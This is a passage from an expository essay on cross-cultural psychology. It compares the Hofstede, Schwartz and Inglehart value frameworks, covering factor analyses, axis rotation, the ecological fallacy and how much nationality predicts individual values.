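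At the country level, the items for autonomy and embeddedness lay along the diagonal of Inglehart's map. This roughly agrees with the rotation, because 27 degrees is closer to the diagonal, at 45 degrees, than to the self-expression axis. None of Inglehart's items fell into the regions for hierarchy and mastery or for egalitarianism and harmony. This is understandable, since his questions cover God, abortion, trust and petitions, but not wealth, personal success or helping others.

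The results for individuals were similar. Inglehart's items formed a line across Schwartz's circle, from a point between stimulation and self-direction to a point near security and tradition. They did not capture the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Only one Schwartz item, for self-direction, was close to Inglehart's self-expression items.

None of Schwartz's items captured Inglehart's survival values among individuals. This is partly because Schwartz defines values as goals, and the survival pole includes unhappiness and distrust, which are not goals. A researcher who wants to measure how insecure people feel would need more than Schwartz's questionnaire.

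Dobewall and Rudnev also compared the country-level map with the individual-level one using Tucker's phi, a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two patterns are identical. Phi exceeded 0.90, so the items are arranged in much the same way at both levels, although the correlations between the two frameworks are far weaker among individuals.

### Kaasa's rings

Kaasa thought measurement problems could distort correlations, so she instead compared Hofstede, Schwartz and Inglehart's descriptions of their dimensions, ignoring the wording of their survey questions. She collected keywords from these descriptions, such as "ambition", "obedience" and "tolerance", and merged those with nearly the same meaning.

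She then arranged the keywords in a circle:

1. She placed the keywords for one dimension on a plane, with its two poles on opposite sides of the centre.
2. She looked for dimensions that shared some of these keywords and drew them as neighbouring axes.
3. She moved the shared keywords between the two axes, and left those belonging to only one dimension on its own axis.
4. She repeated the procedure until every dimension had a place.

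Only the order of the axes has meaning in this diagram, not the distances between them. Kaasa left out keywords about anxiety because stress and following rules had not formed a single dimension in later surveys. She left gender equality out of masculinity for a similar reason.

In a simpler version, Kaasa drew each framework as a ring, with its dimensions spread evenly around it. She centred the three rings on the same point and turned them until similar dimensions lined up. Hofstede's ring has his four original dimensions. Schwartz's also has four, because she divided embeddedness in two. One part, which she calls conservatism, covers order, rules and tradition, and the other covers close relationships and mutual dependence. Inglehart's ring has two dimensions, so each lies next to two from Hofstede and two from Schwartz.

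With this division, Kaasa can match uncertainty avoidance with conservatism versus affective autonomy, since both contrast security, order and resistance to change with a willingness to take risks. Individualism is then matched with the other half, embeddedness versus intellectual autonomy. The proposal fits Schwartz's remark that his dimension, unlike Hofstede's individualism, includes openness to change, and his view that tradition and security make life more certain.

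However, Kaasa's method made it likely that uncertainty avoidance would match part of another framework. She assumed that all three frameworks cover the same range of ideas fairly evenly, so every part of one ring has to lie next to part of another. Her rings therefore could not show whether Schwartz had left something out. She also removed anxiety from uncertainty avoidance before matching it. Her proposal thus concerns the dimension as Hofstede described it, and does not imply that his published scores will correlate with conservatism.

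Kaasa's placement of Inglehart's dimensions is harder to defend. Kaasa matched individualism and power distance with traditional versus secular-rational values, and uncertainty avoidance and masculinity with survival versus self-expression. But Inglehart and Oyserman found that individualism correlates closely with self-expression. Kaasa also places the self-expression pole near masculinity because both involve achievement and self-realization, but countries can rank very differently on dimensions whose descriptions share keywords. Norway and Sweden rank among the highest on self-expression and have the two lowest masculinity scores in Hofstede's published table.

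*Elements of Schwartz's Model in the WVS* (2023) tested part of the scheme using the ten Schwartz portraits in the World Values Survey. It found support for Kaasa's placement of Schwartz's dimensions, but also contradictions among the keywords for hierarchy versus egalitarianism and mastery versus harmony, some of which may belong at the opposite pole. The study proposes renaming harmony "conformity". The conceptual match between masculinity and mastery depends on these keywords, so it is less certain if they are unreliable.

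Kaasa's scheme does not include Hofstede's two later dimensions. Long-term orientation, at least in Minkov's revised form, flexibility versus monumentalism, seems to have no counterpart in Schwartz's framework. It separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa, and Minkov and Kaasa (2024) report in *Aligning Schwartz's model of culture with that of Minkov-Hofstede* that no Schwartz dimension captures this contrast. The unmatched axis in Dobewall and Strack's study suggests a similar gap. Brazil and Japan were among the countries whose positions on that axis differed between Inglehart's rotated map and Schwartz's.

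## Are the frameworks different views of one map?

In Dobewall and Strack's comparison, rotation aligned only one of Inglehart's axes with one of Schwartz's. Several researchers still argue that the country-level models all describe the same two dimensions and differ mainly in how their axes are rotated. Minkov holds the strongest version of this view. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Webinar in February* (2025), he and his colleagues regard every valid and reproducible dimension of culture, from any model, as essentially a variant of individualism versus collectivism or flexibility versus monumentalism. The Inglehart–Welzel map would then be a rotated and flipped version of Minkov's.

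If this is right, independent collections of national scores should produce the same two factors, every major framework should contain both, and no third dimension should appear repeatedly. Even then, the shared dimensions might mostly measure economic development.

### Pooling the published scores

*A Test of the Reproducibility of the Clustering of Cultural Variables* (Fog, 2021) tested the claim on scores that other researchers had published. Fog factor-analysed two independent sets of cultural variables, meaning national scores on dimensions such as individualism or emotional display, and found the same two factors in both. One, which he called the superfactor, combined development and modernization with collectivism, conservatism and the strictness of norms. The other, the East Asian factor, combined several traits on which East Asian countries stand out. Any further factors differed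 between the two sets. Fog had predicted the superfactor from a theory about how people respond to collective danger, but he had not predicted the East Asian factor.

Fog (2023), in *Two-Dimensional Models of Cultural Differences*, then pooled 92 variables from 33 studies that together covered 125 countries. He accepted any study that aimed to measure cultural differences by surveying people in at least 20 countries, whatever its quality. He left out personality tests and national statistics. He also excluded studies that had tried to replicate his two factors, because they would have biased the result in his favour.

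Only two countries appeared in all 33 studies, so the combined table had many gaps. Fog dropped the variables covering fewer than 25 countries, and then the countries with scores on fewer than half of the remaining variables. This left 87 variables and 47 countries, with a quarter of the cells still empty.

Ordinary factor analysis cannot handle such a table. It needs complete data and more countries than variables, because the scores of 47 countries can differ in at most 46 independent ways. Fog instead used full information maximum likelihood, which finds the factors that make the available scores most probable without filling in the missing ones. He did have to estimate missing scores to place countries on a map. For the 47 countries, he used the 40 most complete variables, which were missing 5.7 percent of their values. He then added rougher positions for 32 more countries.

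He also chose quartimax rotation, which maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. A variable with a loading of 0.7 on one axis and 0 on the other adds 0.24 to this sum. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes both loadings to about 0.5, and the variable then adds only 0.12. Quartimax therefore favours solutions in which many variables load on one large factor. The more common varimax rotation tends to spread the variance more evenly. Fog preferred quartimax because so many of his variables were correlated, and because small changes in the list of variables can radically change a varimax solution.

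| Factor | Share of variance | Countries at the low end | Countries at the high end | Similar dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | Poor and war-torn countries, mainly in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia | Northern European welfare states | Minkov's individualism, Welzel's emancipative values |
| Second | 15% | East Asian countries | Mainly Latin American countries, and some African ones | Long-term orientation and Minkov's flexibility, both reversed |
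| Third to fifth | 11%, 6% and 6% | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | None |

Rotating the axes changes how the variance is split between the two factors, here 34 and 15 percent, but not the total of 49 percent. Fog's axes are close to the ones that give the first factor as much variance as possible. Turning them by 45 degrees would give each factor about 24.5 percent, so the first would no longer look dominant.

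Fog also analysed studies of organizational culture, such as Hofstede's and GLOBE's, separately from studies of national culture. Two factors accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in the organizational studies and 54 percent in the national ones. The same groups of countries scored highest and lowest on the factors in both analyses. This is good evidence for the shared map, because the organizational studies surveyed employees and managers about work, while most of the national studies covered different people and other subjects.

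The pool has two weaknesses. The first is that many of its variables are new versions of older ones. *Individualism–collectivism*, by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, re-examines Hofstede's individualism scores. Its *Online Supplementary Materials* report correlations across 37 countries between five sets of national scores for individualism or autonomy, taken from Hofstede, Minkov, GLOBE, Schwartz and the World Values Survey. All of the correlations are between 0.70 and 0.92, so the frameworks agree closely. But if a researcher adds several such measures to one analysis, they will form a large factor simply because the same thing has been counted several times. Fog acknowledges that popular topics carry more weight in his results. His 34 percent is thus a share of what researchers have chosen to measure, and it would change if they had published more on topics such as humour or honesty.

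The other weakness is that countries are not independent cases. Neighbours share religions, languages and colonial histories, so 47 countries contain much less information than 47 unrelated societies would. If the world had only three regions, and all countries within a region had identical scores, two factors would account for all of the variation, whatever questions researchers asked, because any three points lie on a plane. The real world is more varied, but two-dimensional maps may succeed partly because there are few large cultural regions. The webinar announcement notes that Minkov's dimensions run roughly along the Earth's north–south and east–west axes, which is supposed to make them more objective, but regional clustering would also produce such an alignment.

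### Fitting other models onto one plane

Kaasa and Minkov tried a more direct test in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* Using data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, they replicated Inglehart's two dimensions even after taking account of criticisms of his choice of questions. They then rotated the axes by various angles and aligned them with several other published pairs of dimensions.

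Their success is informative, but choosing the angle afterwards makes a match easier to find. If a published dimension correlates at 0.5 with each of two uncorrelated axes, a new axis halfway between them will correlate with it at 0.71, the square root of 0.5² + 0.5². The second pair of axes is a stricter test, because the angle that suits the first pair has already fixed the second pair's direction. Dobewall and Strack's comparison failed this test. Beugelsdijk and Welzel repeat Welzel's earlier claim that Schwartz's two main axes are the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map turned by 45 degrees, but Dobewall and Strack got the best match at 27 degrees.

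The evidence is better for Minkov's version of Hofstede's model. Komisarof and Akaliyski explain in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that Hofstede's individualism was often seen as a contrast between East and West. In Minkov's revised scores, the most individualist countries are in northwestern Europe and the most collectivist are in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, while East Asian countries have moved to the middle or beyond. The revised dimension therefore points in nearly the same direction as Fog's first factor. Fog also found that Minkov's two dimensions closely match Fog's two factors. Inglehart's two dimensions are each related almost equally to both factors, as would be expected if they were rotated by about 45 degrees.

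Fog disagrees with Kaasa and Minkov about what follows from this. Kaasa and Minkov hold that no placement of the axes is right or wrong, because every placement describes the same relationships. Fog wants the first axis to follow the diagonal of the Inglehart–Welzel map, because countries tend to cluster along it and successive generations have moved roughly along it. A single explanation, such as growing security, could then apply to a single dimension. Both positions can be correct. The distances between countries don't determine where the axes should go, but a researcher with a theory of why countries change can reasonably draw an axis along the path of that change.

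In 2023, *Elements of Schwartz's Model in the WVS* placed Schwartz's ten portraits on the map that already contained Inglehart's and Minkov's dimensions. The results broadly supported Kaasa's scheme, but placing an item on a map does not show that the map captures it well. A researcher can place any item by correlating it with the two axes. If the correlations are 0.3 and 0.2, the item gets a definite direction, but the two axes together account for only 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, or 13 percent, of its variance, and the map leaves out the other 87 percent. To show that Schwartz's framework contains nothing beyond the two dimensions, a researcher would have to find that they leave little reliable variation in his items unexplained.

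### The contrast missing from Schwartz's model

Schwartz's framework is the hardest of the three to fit into a shared map, because none of its dimensions separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa. In 2024 Minkov and Kaasa argued that this happens because Schwartz centres the ratings and uses multidimensional scaling, which can place two items on opposite sides of a map even when they are not negatively correlated. When they ran a principal component analysis (a close relative of factor analysis) on the uncentred ratings, they obtained a version of the two-dimensional model.

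They see mastery versus harmony as another sign that something is wrong with Schwartz's model, since it follows no geographical or economic pattern and predicts little. It is fair to criticize the dimension for predicting little, but not for lacking a geographical pattern, because a real cultural difference might well cut across regions and income levels. If researchers reject every dimension that doesn't fit the familiar map, they can never find out that the map is incomplete.

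Minkov and Kaasa accept that centring is not wrong in an absolute sense, but object that it leaves an impoverished picture of the world. However, the differences it removes could partly reflect how people habitually answer questionnaires. Fog notes that East Asians tend to give less extreme and less negative answers, and suspects that this contributed to his second factor. If the contrast between East Asia and Latin America disappears once the ratings are centred, Schwartz could also reply that it was never a difference in value priorities.

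This reply may work for Schwartz's questionnaire, but the East Asian contrast still appears to be real. Komisarof and Akaliyski explain that Minkov and Kaasa calculated flexibility for 47 countries from how far people want children to learn thrift as opposed to obedience and religious faith. Respondents choose these qualities from a list, so a preference for moderate ratings cannot affect the result. Flexibility also predicts national differences in educational achievement, which is measured with tests, not opinion surveys. Schwartz's dimensions cannot explain those differences. No rotation of Schwartz's standard scores can therefore recover a country's position on the contrast.

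There are several explanations for the contrast, none of them well established. One is relational mobility, or how freely people can choose and leave relationships. Rice farmers who share an irrigation system depend on the same neighbours for life, so they have good reason to save, persevere and avoid open conflict. Herders can move away more easily, and herding was historically more important in Latin America. Fog admits that relational mobility cannot be the whole explanation, because it should be highest in industrial societies, yet Latin American countries score higher on his second factor than European ones. He adds colonial settlement and ethnic diversity as causes.

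### Two dimensions or three?

Beugelsdijk and Welzel wanted to combine Hofstede's dimensions with Inglehart's theory of generational change, and they needed three dimensions to do it. Their data came from 495,011 people in 110 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2014. They started with 237 questions about attitudes and kept those that correlated at 0.5 or more with at least one of Hofstede's six dimensions and that enough countries had asked repeatedly. Fifteen questions remained. A factor analysis of the averages of 63 countries gave three factors, which accounted for 27, 26 and 19 percent of the variance:

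- Collectivism versus individualism: whether people live to make their parents proud, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, whether businesses should be privately owned, and whether employers should prefer their own nationals when jobs are scarce.
- Duty versus joy: happiness, leisure, a feeling of control over one's life, postmaterialist goals, and whether children should learn thrift.
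- Distrust versus trust: confidence in political parties and the courts, and trust in other people.

Much of the apparent conflict between these shares and Fog's dominant first factor comes from rotation. Beugelsdijk and Welzel also report the factors' eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each factor accounts for before rotation. Dividing these by the 15 questions gives shares of about 33, 21 and 17 percent. The first factor is again the largest, and its share is almost the same as in Fog's study.

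The third factor is harder to reconcile with a two-dimensional map, because the questions about trust formed a factor of their own instead of lining up with the other two. Beugelsdijk and Welzel chose questions that resembled Hofstede's dimensions, and they included the ones about trust because these correlate with uncertainty avoidance, a dimension that Minkov rejects. This makes their study a poor guide to how important trust is compared with everything else people might be asked about, but it doesn't explain the separate factor. Confidence in the courts is a judgement about the courts, not a value, but Inglehart's map has the same problem because it includes happiness and trust in other people.

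The dimensions also changed differently over time. Beugelsdijk and Welzel's regression shows a generational shift on the third dimension in the opposite direction from the others, although they write in their introduction that there was no clear shift. They compared people born in different periods, holding constant each country's fixed characteristics and its income when each generation was growing up. The middle columns below show how far people born from 1980 to 1999 differed from two older generations, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

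| Dimension | Compared with people born 1900–1919 | Compared with people born 1920–1939 | Correlation with income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | +26 | +6 | 0.71 |
| Joy | +25 | +18 | 0.51 |
| Trust | −17 | −6 (not significant) | 0.24 |

Only 21 countries had enough respondents from the oldest generation, so the differences in the first column are less reliable than they look. The comparison with people born between 1920 and 1939 uses the same 65 countries throughout, and it shows modest changes in individualism and trust. Trust also fell by 10 points between the first and last surveys of 44 countries, while individualism and joy rose. A map with only two axes, both about modernization, would not show this decline.

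Fog's data also point to a third dimension. If his 87 variables had been unrelated, the largest factor across 47 countries would have explained about 6 percent of the variance by chance. His third factor explains 11 percent, while his fourth and fifth explain no more than would be expected by chance. Fog's own comparison with random data also put three factors above the level expected by chance and two just below it. He nevertheless concentrates on two factors because further ones have been hard to interpret and have not reappeared in other studies.

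The third factor's failure to reappear is a good reason for caution. The factor may be an accident of this collection of variables, or few studies may have asked the questions that would reveal it. Either way, the first two factors leave 51 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that is error, since the pool included small and unrepresentative samples. For instance, two measures of the strictness of a country's norms correlated with the first factor at −0.42 and −0.81, although they are meant to measure the same thing. The rest may be real differences that only a few variables capture. Fog warns that his result does not mean that two dimensions fully describe culture.

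Even within the World Values Survey, the number of dimensions depends on the questions and on the analyst's choices. Beugelsdijk and Welzel acknowledge that the 20 items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map produce only one dimension unless the researcher sets the software to extract two. Two dimensions are therefore a convenient summary that preserves the differences researchers have found most often, but the data do not require exactly two.

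### Is the first factor culture or development?

Fog's first factor correlates at 0.74 with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The two share about 55 percent of their variance. The factor might measure cultural differences that accompany development, or it might be an indirect measure of development itself.

Fog approached this by controlling for the index, which amounts to comparing countries at the same level of development. For a variable *V*, the first factor *F* and the index *H*, the controlled correlation is

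(*r*(VF) − *r*(VH) × *r*(FH)) / √((1 − *r*(VH)²) × (1 − *r*(FH)²)),

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two things in brackets. Take two invented variables that both correlate with the first factor at 0.60. One correlates with the index at 0.80. Its controlled correlation with the factor is only 0.02, so development explains nearly all of the link. The other correlates with the index at 0.40, and its controlled correlation is 0.49, so most of the link remains.

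In the real data, 64 of 91 cultural variables correlated significantly with the first factor, and 54 of them still did after Fog controlled for development. Democracy, freedom, low corruption, happiness and the absence of violent conflict also remained related to the factor. The prevalence of infectious disease did not, which weakens theories that trace collectivism to disease.

These results show that the first factor captures more than the Human Development Index, but that test is easy to pass. Fog constructed the factor from many of the same cultural variables, so anything they share beyond the index will remain after controlling for it. The index also covers only life expectancy, schooling and income, while development includes peace, honest government and a welfare state. A country that has been rich for a century may also differ from one that became rich recently, even if both now have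 the same score.

Fog counts the economy and technology as material culture, so he does not treat culture and development as rivals. He thinks that the economy, technology, social institutions and people's values strengthen one another until they move together as one factor. This plausibly explains why the factor is so large, but it also makes the factor unsuitable for testing whether values cause economic growth, because the factor already contains both. Fog adds that the parts can move separately, as freedom and democracy have recently declined worldwide while economies have grown.

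Beugelsdijk and Welzel have better evidence on this question because they compared generations within the same country. After they controlled for generation and each country's fixed characteristics, income had a small effect on individualism. The income gap between the United States and Thailand corresponded to 5 points out of 100 on individualism and 14 on joy. Yet individualism is the dimension most closely correlated with income across countries. Much of that correlation must therefore come from long-standing differences between rich and poor countries, or from changes that affected whole generations, rather than from each country's income growth during the twentieth century.

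The long-standing differences may still have economic origins. After Beugelsdijk and Welzel removed the effects of income and generation, the remaining differences in individualism between countries correlated at 0.86 with how early their birth rates began to fall, and at 0.85 with a climate index that is highest in places with cold winters, mild summers and reliable rain. Welzel argues that farmers in such places could do without centrally controlled irrigation and so became more independent. But an early fall in the birth rate is also a sign of early modernization, so these data can't show whether the stable part of a country's score is inherited culture or a result of having developed first.

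The confound can also produce correlations between frameworks. Two sets of scores that each correlate at 0.74 with the Human Development Index and have nothing else in common would still correlate with each other at 0.74², or about 0.55. The five measures of individualism and autonomy that Akaliyski and colleagues compared correlate more strongly than this, so they probably share something beyond what the index measures. A shared link to development could be enough to explain a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 between dimensions from different frameworks.

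## Can a framework built to compare countries describe a person?

The shared cultural maps plot national averages, so they show where Japan or Brazil falls but not where any particular Japanese or Brazilian person does. The same dimensions can describe individuals only if answers that go together across countries also go together across people. Even then, if people within a country differ a lot, the country's score is a poor guess about any one of them.

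### Hofstede's dimensions

The questions behind Hofstede's dimensions do not correlate among individuals as they do among countries, as he said himself. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (Brewer and Venaik, 2014) reproduces the correlations he published for the questions behind two of his indices. The individual-level correlations are medians from five occupational groups, and the country-level correlations come from 53 national averages.

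| Index | Pair of answers | Across individuals | Across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Employees are unafraid to disagree; own boss is directive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| | Employees are unafraid to disagree; prefers a consultative boss | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| | Own boss is directive; prefers a consultative boss | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Rules should not be broken; plans to stay in the job | 0.14 | 0.58 |
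| | Rules should not be broken; feels stress | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| | Plans to stay in the job; feels stress | −0.11 | 0.44 |

Hofstede wrote that cultures "are not king-size individuals", and his questions do not form reliable scales for measuring a person. Used that way, the three uncertainty avoidance questions would have an alpha of about 0.03, and the power distance questions about 0.01. Hanel and colleagues also found low reliability when they gave Hofstede's questions to students. An employee who felt tense was no more likely than a relaxed one to insist on rules, so there was no personal trait of uncertainty avoidance to measure. But countries with more tense employees also had more employees who insisted on rules.

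Many researchers applied Hofstede's dimensions to individuals anyway. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede cites a review of 180 studies that used his framework, at least 100 of which had done this. In *Hofstede and Migliore*, he objected that a study by Laura Ann Migliore with 216 respondents had a cross-cultural sample size of only two, because it compared two countries.

Brewer and Venaik separate three errors that people call the ecological fallacy:

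- Averaging: assuming that every member of a group has the group's average score.
- Structural: assuming that two things related across groups are equally related across people. In American data that W. S. Robinson analysed in 1950, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at 0.95 across nine regions and 0.77 across states, but the correlation across individuals was only 0.20.
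- Measurement: assuming that questions which form one dimension across countries also form one across people.

Hofstede's warning concerns the measurement error. Studying large groups instead of individuals doesn't remove it, because the questions still don't form a single scale. One of Brewer and Venaik's examples, a paper on chief executives' pay in 23 countries, used Hofstede's national scores and explained the results by saying that people in individualist countries put their own needs first. Brewer and Venaik picked five such papers from leading journals because they contained the error, so the papers don't show how common it is.

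They go slightly too far when they conclude that a high national score for uncertainty avoidance does not mean that people in that country have much of what the index measures. The index is calculated from people's answers, and employees in high-scoring countries did tend to report more stress. A researcher may compare countries on stress, or on attitudes to rules, one question at a time, but it is a mistake to treat the three answers as a single quality that a person has more or less of.

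GLOBE is a less clear case, because its researchers wrote each set of questions to measure one thing. Its four questions on uncertainty avoidance practices had loadings of 0.70 to 0.93 across societies and 0.37 to 0.58 among people within them. GLOBE's researchers called the within-society loadings extremely weak, but these loadings look moderate and suggest that managers who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others. Still, the questions ask managers to describe their society, so the scale would measure a manager's view of that society and not the manager's own values.

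### Schwartz's two theories and Inglehart's one index

Schwartz developed his theory of individual values before his theory for societies (*Studying Values*, 2011). In *Values*, a chapter from the same year, he writes that one theory would be enough if culture were personality on a larger scale, or if a person's values were a small copy of the culture, but he accepts neither assumption. In his view, basic values are an aspect of personality, while cultural orientations underlie and justify a society's institutions. Because the two serve different purposes, there is no reason to expect them to have the same dimensions.

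Inglehart's postmaterialism index classifies individual respondents, and a country's score summarizes how common postmaterialists are there. The index therefore has a clear meaning for both people and countries.

His two later dimensions are a mixed case, since their weights come from national averages. Researchers can apply the same weights to one person's answers, but individual answers are less closely related to each other than national averages are, partly because of random error. Someone may misread a question or be in a bad mood, and such effects largely cancel out in the average of a thousand people. Random error weakens correlations without changing their direction. Dobewall and Rudnev's results fit this pattern, with similar maps at both levels but weaker correlations among individuals. Random error cannot explain all of Hofstede's results, because two of the six correlations change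 sign.

### Do Schwartz's items have the same structure at both levels?

Schwartz had analysed individuals and countries separately, so he had never measured how much the two structures differ. He did so with Fischer, Vauclair and other colleagues in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010), which used SVS data from 53 and 66 countries to test whether the items have the same structure at both levels (isomorphism).

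They used multidimensional scaling to map the items at each level. The maps can't be compared directly because their orientation and size are arbitrary, as if one map of a region had south at the top and used a different scale. The team used generalized Procrustes analysis to shift, turn and resize the maps until they overlapped as closely as possible. The remaining distances between matching items measure how much the structures differ.

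The structures were substantially similar, but the measures of fit fell somewhat short of isomorphism. Fischer and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to two causes:

- The number of countries. With 53 countries, two unrelated items would correlate more strongly than 0.15 more than a quarter of the time, so chance alone moves items around the map.
- Shifts in individual items. Some items belong with different neighbours at the two levels, as humility and wisdom do in Schwartz's theories.

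The first cause suggests that the true structures are more alike than the maps, while the second is a real difference. Since the two causes explain only some of the mismatch, the test doesn't show that one theory would be enough for both levels, but it does weaken the case for treating them as entirely separate. Hofstede's failure to find matching dimensions among individuals is probably due largely to his questions, which mixed preferences, plans, stress and descriptions of the boss, whereas all SVS items ask how important something is to the respondent.

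### How much does nationality reveal?

Even if the structures matched perfectly, a country's score would describe its citizens well only if people within a country were similar and countries differed from one another.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined this with three questionnaires:

| Data | Respondents | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 41,968 students and teachers | 67 |
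| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 42,359 people in representative samples | 19, all European |
| World Values Survey | 84,887 people in representative samples | 62 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important nearly everywhere, and people largely agreed on them. Only conformity fit the view of culture as a set of shared meanings that differs between societies. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that culture does not determine people's values, at least in the strong sense some writers had claimed. They also ruled out two artefacts: habits of using the rating scale, and people's tendency to judge themselves against their compatriots.

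This result is a smaller problem for Schwartz's country-level theory than it seems, because people under the same cultural pressure can have different priorities.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 percent of the variation in his four original dimensions lay within countries. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies. They also cite estimates of the share between countries that are much lower than the remaining 20 percent. Hofstede put it at 4.2 percent of the variance in the IBM answers, and a later reanalysis by Gerhart and Fang put it at 1 to 7 percent.

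The estimates of 20 percent and 4 percent can both be right, because Taras and colleagues analysed the averages of whole samples, such as a class of students or a group of managers. Suppose the variance between people is 100, with 4 between countries, 16 between groups in the same country and 80 between people in the same group. Averaging 100 people from one group reduces the 80 to 0.8. Countries then account for 4 of the remaining 20.8, or 19 percent. The 4 percent estimate is more relevant to a single person.

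Neither figure is exact. Taras and colleagues treated the Arab countries as one unit and the Scandinavian countries as another, so they counted a difference between Sweden and Norway as variation within a country. IBM employees in different countries may also have been more alike than the general populations of those countries are.

The next table shows how well nationality would predict a person's score for different values of *s*, the share of variance that lies between countries. The figures hold if scores follow a normal distribution and every country has the same internal spread. The best guess is the national average, which reduces the typical error from one standard deviation to √(1 − *s*) standard deviations. The last column compares two random people, one from a country one standard deviation above the average country and one from a country equally far below it. About five in six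 pairs of countries are closer together than those two countries are.

| Share between countries | Reduction in the typical error | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 61% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 11% | 76% |
| 30% | 16% | 82% |

With a share of 4 percent, a guess about the two people based on nationality would be right 61 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. The same limit applies when someone asks an AI model to answer as a typical citizen of some country and treats the result as a description of an individual.

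National averages can be reliable even when only a small share of the variance in individual scores lies between countries. If that share is *s*, the reliability of an average over *n* people is *ns* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*). With a share of 4 percent, it is about 0.81 for 100 respondents per country and 0.98 for 1,000. A survey can thus rank countries very consistently on a dimension even though a country's average is almost no help in predicting one citizen's score.

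The share also depends on what a question is about. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) analysed 243 questions from the World Values Survey and found average shares of 31 percent for sexuality and 26 percent for religion, but less than 10 percent for the qualities people want in children. Inglehart's dimensions include questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, so nationality should reveal more about a person's place on his map than about their ranking of Schwartz's values. Combining several related questions also cancels out some of the error in each, which raises the share further. This helps explain why Inglehart and Welzel found such large gaps between countries on the two axes.

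### Are these two separate sciences?

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that the confusion persists because researchers from two traditions share a field without recognizing how different their aims are. Cross-cultural psychologists mainly study how culture shapes individual minds. They look for hidden qualities of people, such as traits or values, that supposedly exist whether or not anyone measures them. The other tradition, which Minkov and colleagues call comparative culturology and trace to Hofstede, compares societies. Their co-authors include Welzel, Bond, Kaasa, Akaliyski and Smith, so the argument has support well beyond Hofstede's own circle.

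In comparative culturology, a dimension is something researchers construct. Minkov and colleagues call it an ecological manifold, a set of national characteristics that are related both conceptually and in the data and that together explain differences between countries. These characteristics need not share a single hidden cause. The Human Development Index is similar, and nobody rejects it on the grounds that the richest people in a country don't always live the longest. On this view, the two traditions cannot use the same tests of validity, and neither should impose its own on the other.

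The argument answers one common criticism of Hofstede. Spector and colleagues found poor alphas for the VSM across individuals, and Brewer and Venaik point out that one should expect such results from scales built on national averages. The argument is less effective against Gerlach and Eriksson, who found poor alphas across countries. A defender could reply that a manifold doesn't need a high alpha, but its parts must still be statistically related, and the power distance questions tended to move in opposite directions. Without that requirement, researchers could call any set of questions that happened to predict an outcome a dimension of culture.

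Others want the fields to move closer together. Li and Zettler (2025), in *Entangled Minds*, argue that culture shapes people's beliefs, traits and values, while people choose, interpret and change their cultural surroundings. This argument is compatible with measuring societies and individuals separately. To find out how a hierarchical society affects people who value independence, a researcher needs one score for the society and another for each person, and would learn little if both came from the same national average.

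### What an average leaves out

The national average describes individuals poorly, and Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, reject it as a description of countries too. They argue that psychologists add up a scale's items only after checking that the items agree, yet researchers average the scores of a country's people without checking whether those people agree.

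In an invented Country H, half the people put tradition far above stimulation and the other half do the reverse. In Country J, also invented, everyone finds the two equally important. The two countries have identical averages, even though people in H are deeply divided.

Witte and colleagues therefore count types of people instead of averaging scores:

1. They derive an ideal ranking for each of Schwartz's ten values from the circle. A stimulation type, for example, ranks stimulation first, hedonism and self-direction next, and security, conformity and tradition last.
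2. They correlate each person's ten scores with the ten ideal rankings and assign the person to the closest type. Anyone whose best correlation is below 0.50 remains unclassified.
3. They calculate the percentage of each type in each country and rank the types, with the unclassified as an eleventh group.
4. They run a principal component analysis on these rankings to see which countries are alike.

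They applied this to 92,415 people in 30 countries from two rounds of the European Social Survey. Three countries show how much the mixtures can differ (in percent):

| Type | Finland, 2014 | Bulgaria, 2012 | Israel, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 32.0 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Benevolence | 24.9 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Self-direction | 12.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Conformity | 3.3 | 22.5 | 7.7 |
| Tradition | 0.9 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
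| Other types | 5.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Unclassified | 21.3 | 36.8 | 54.0 |

They obtained two independent dimensions from the rankings: alteration versus preservation, and amenability versus dominance. They propose replacing Schwartz's country-level theory with these dimensions. Both resemble the axes of his circle for individuals, so one structure might describe both countries and individuals.

The percentages are informative, but the later steps discard much of that information. In France in 2012, 27.6 percent were universalism types and 19.2 percent benevolence types. In Belgium the figures were 20.0 and 19.7 percent. Both countries get the same ranks for the two types, although universalism leads by 8.4 percentage points in France and only 0.3 in Belgium. The final analysis also had only 11 cases, one for each group.

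The types are rough. With ten values, someone who answered at random would reach a correlation of 0.50 with at least one ideal ranking about a third of the time. About 30 percent of respondents fitted no type, which Witte and colleagues take as a sign of unsystematic preferences. But Schwartz's circle describes how values tend to go together across many people, so a person who cares about both achievement and benevolence may be an exception to that tendency rather than someone with unsystematic preferences.

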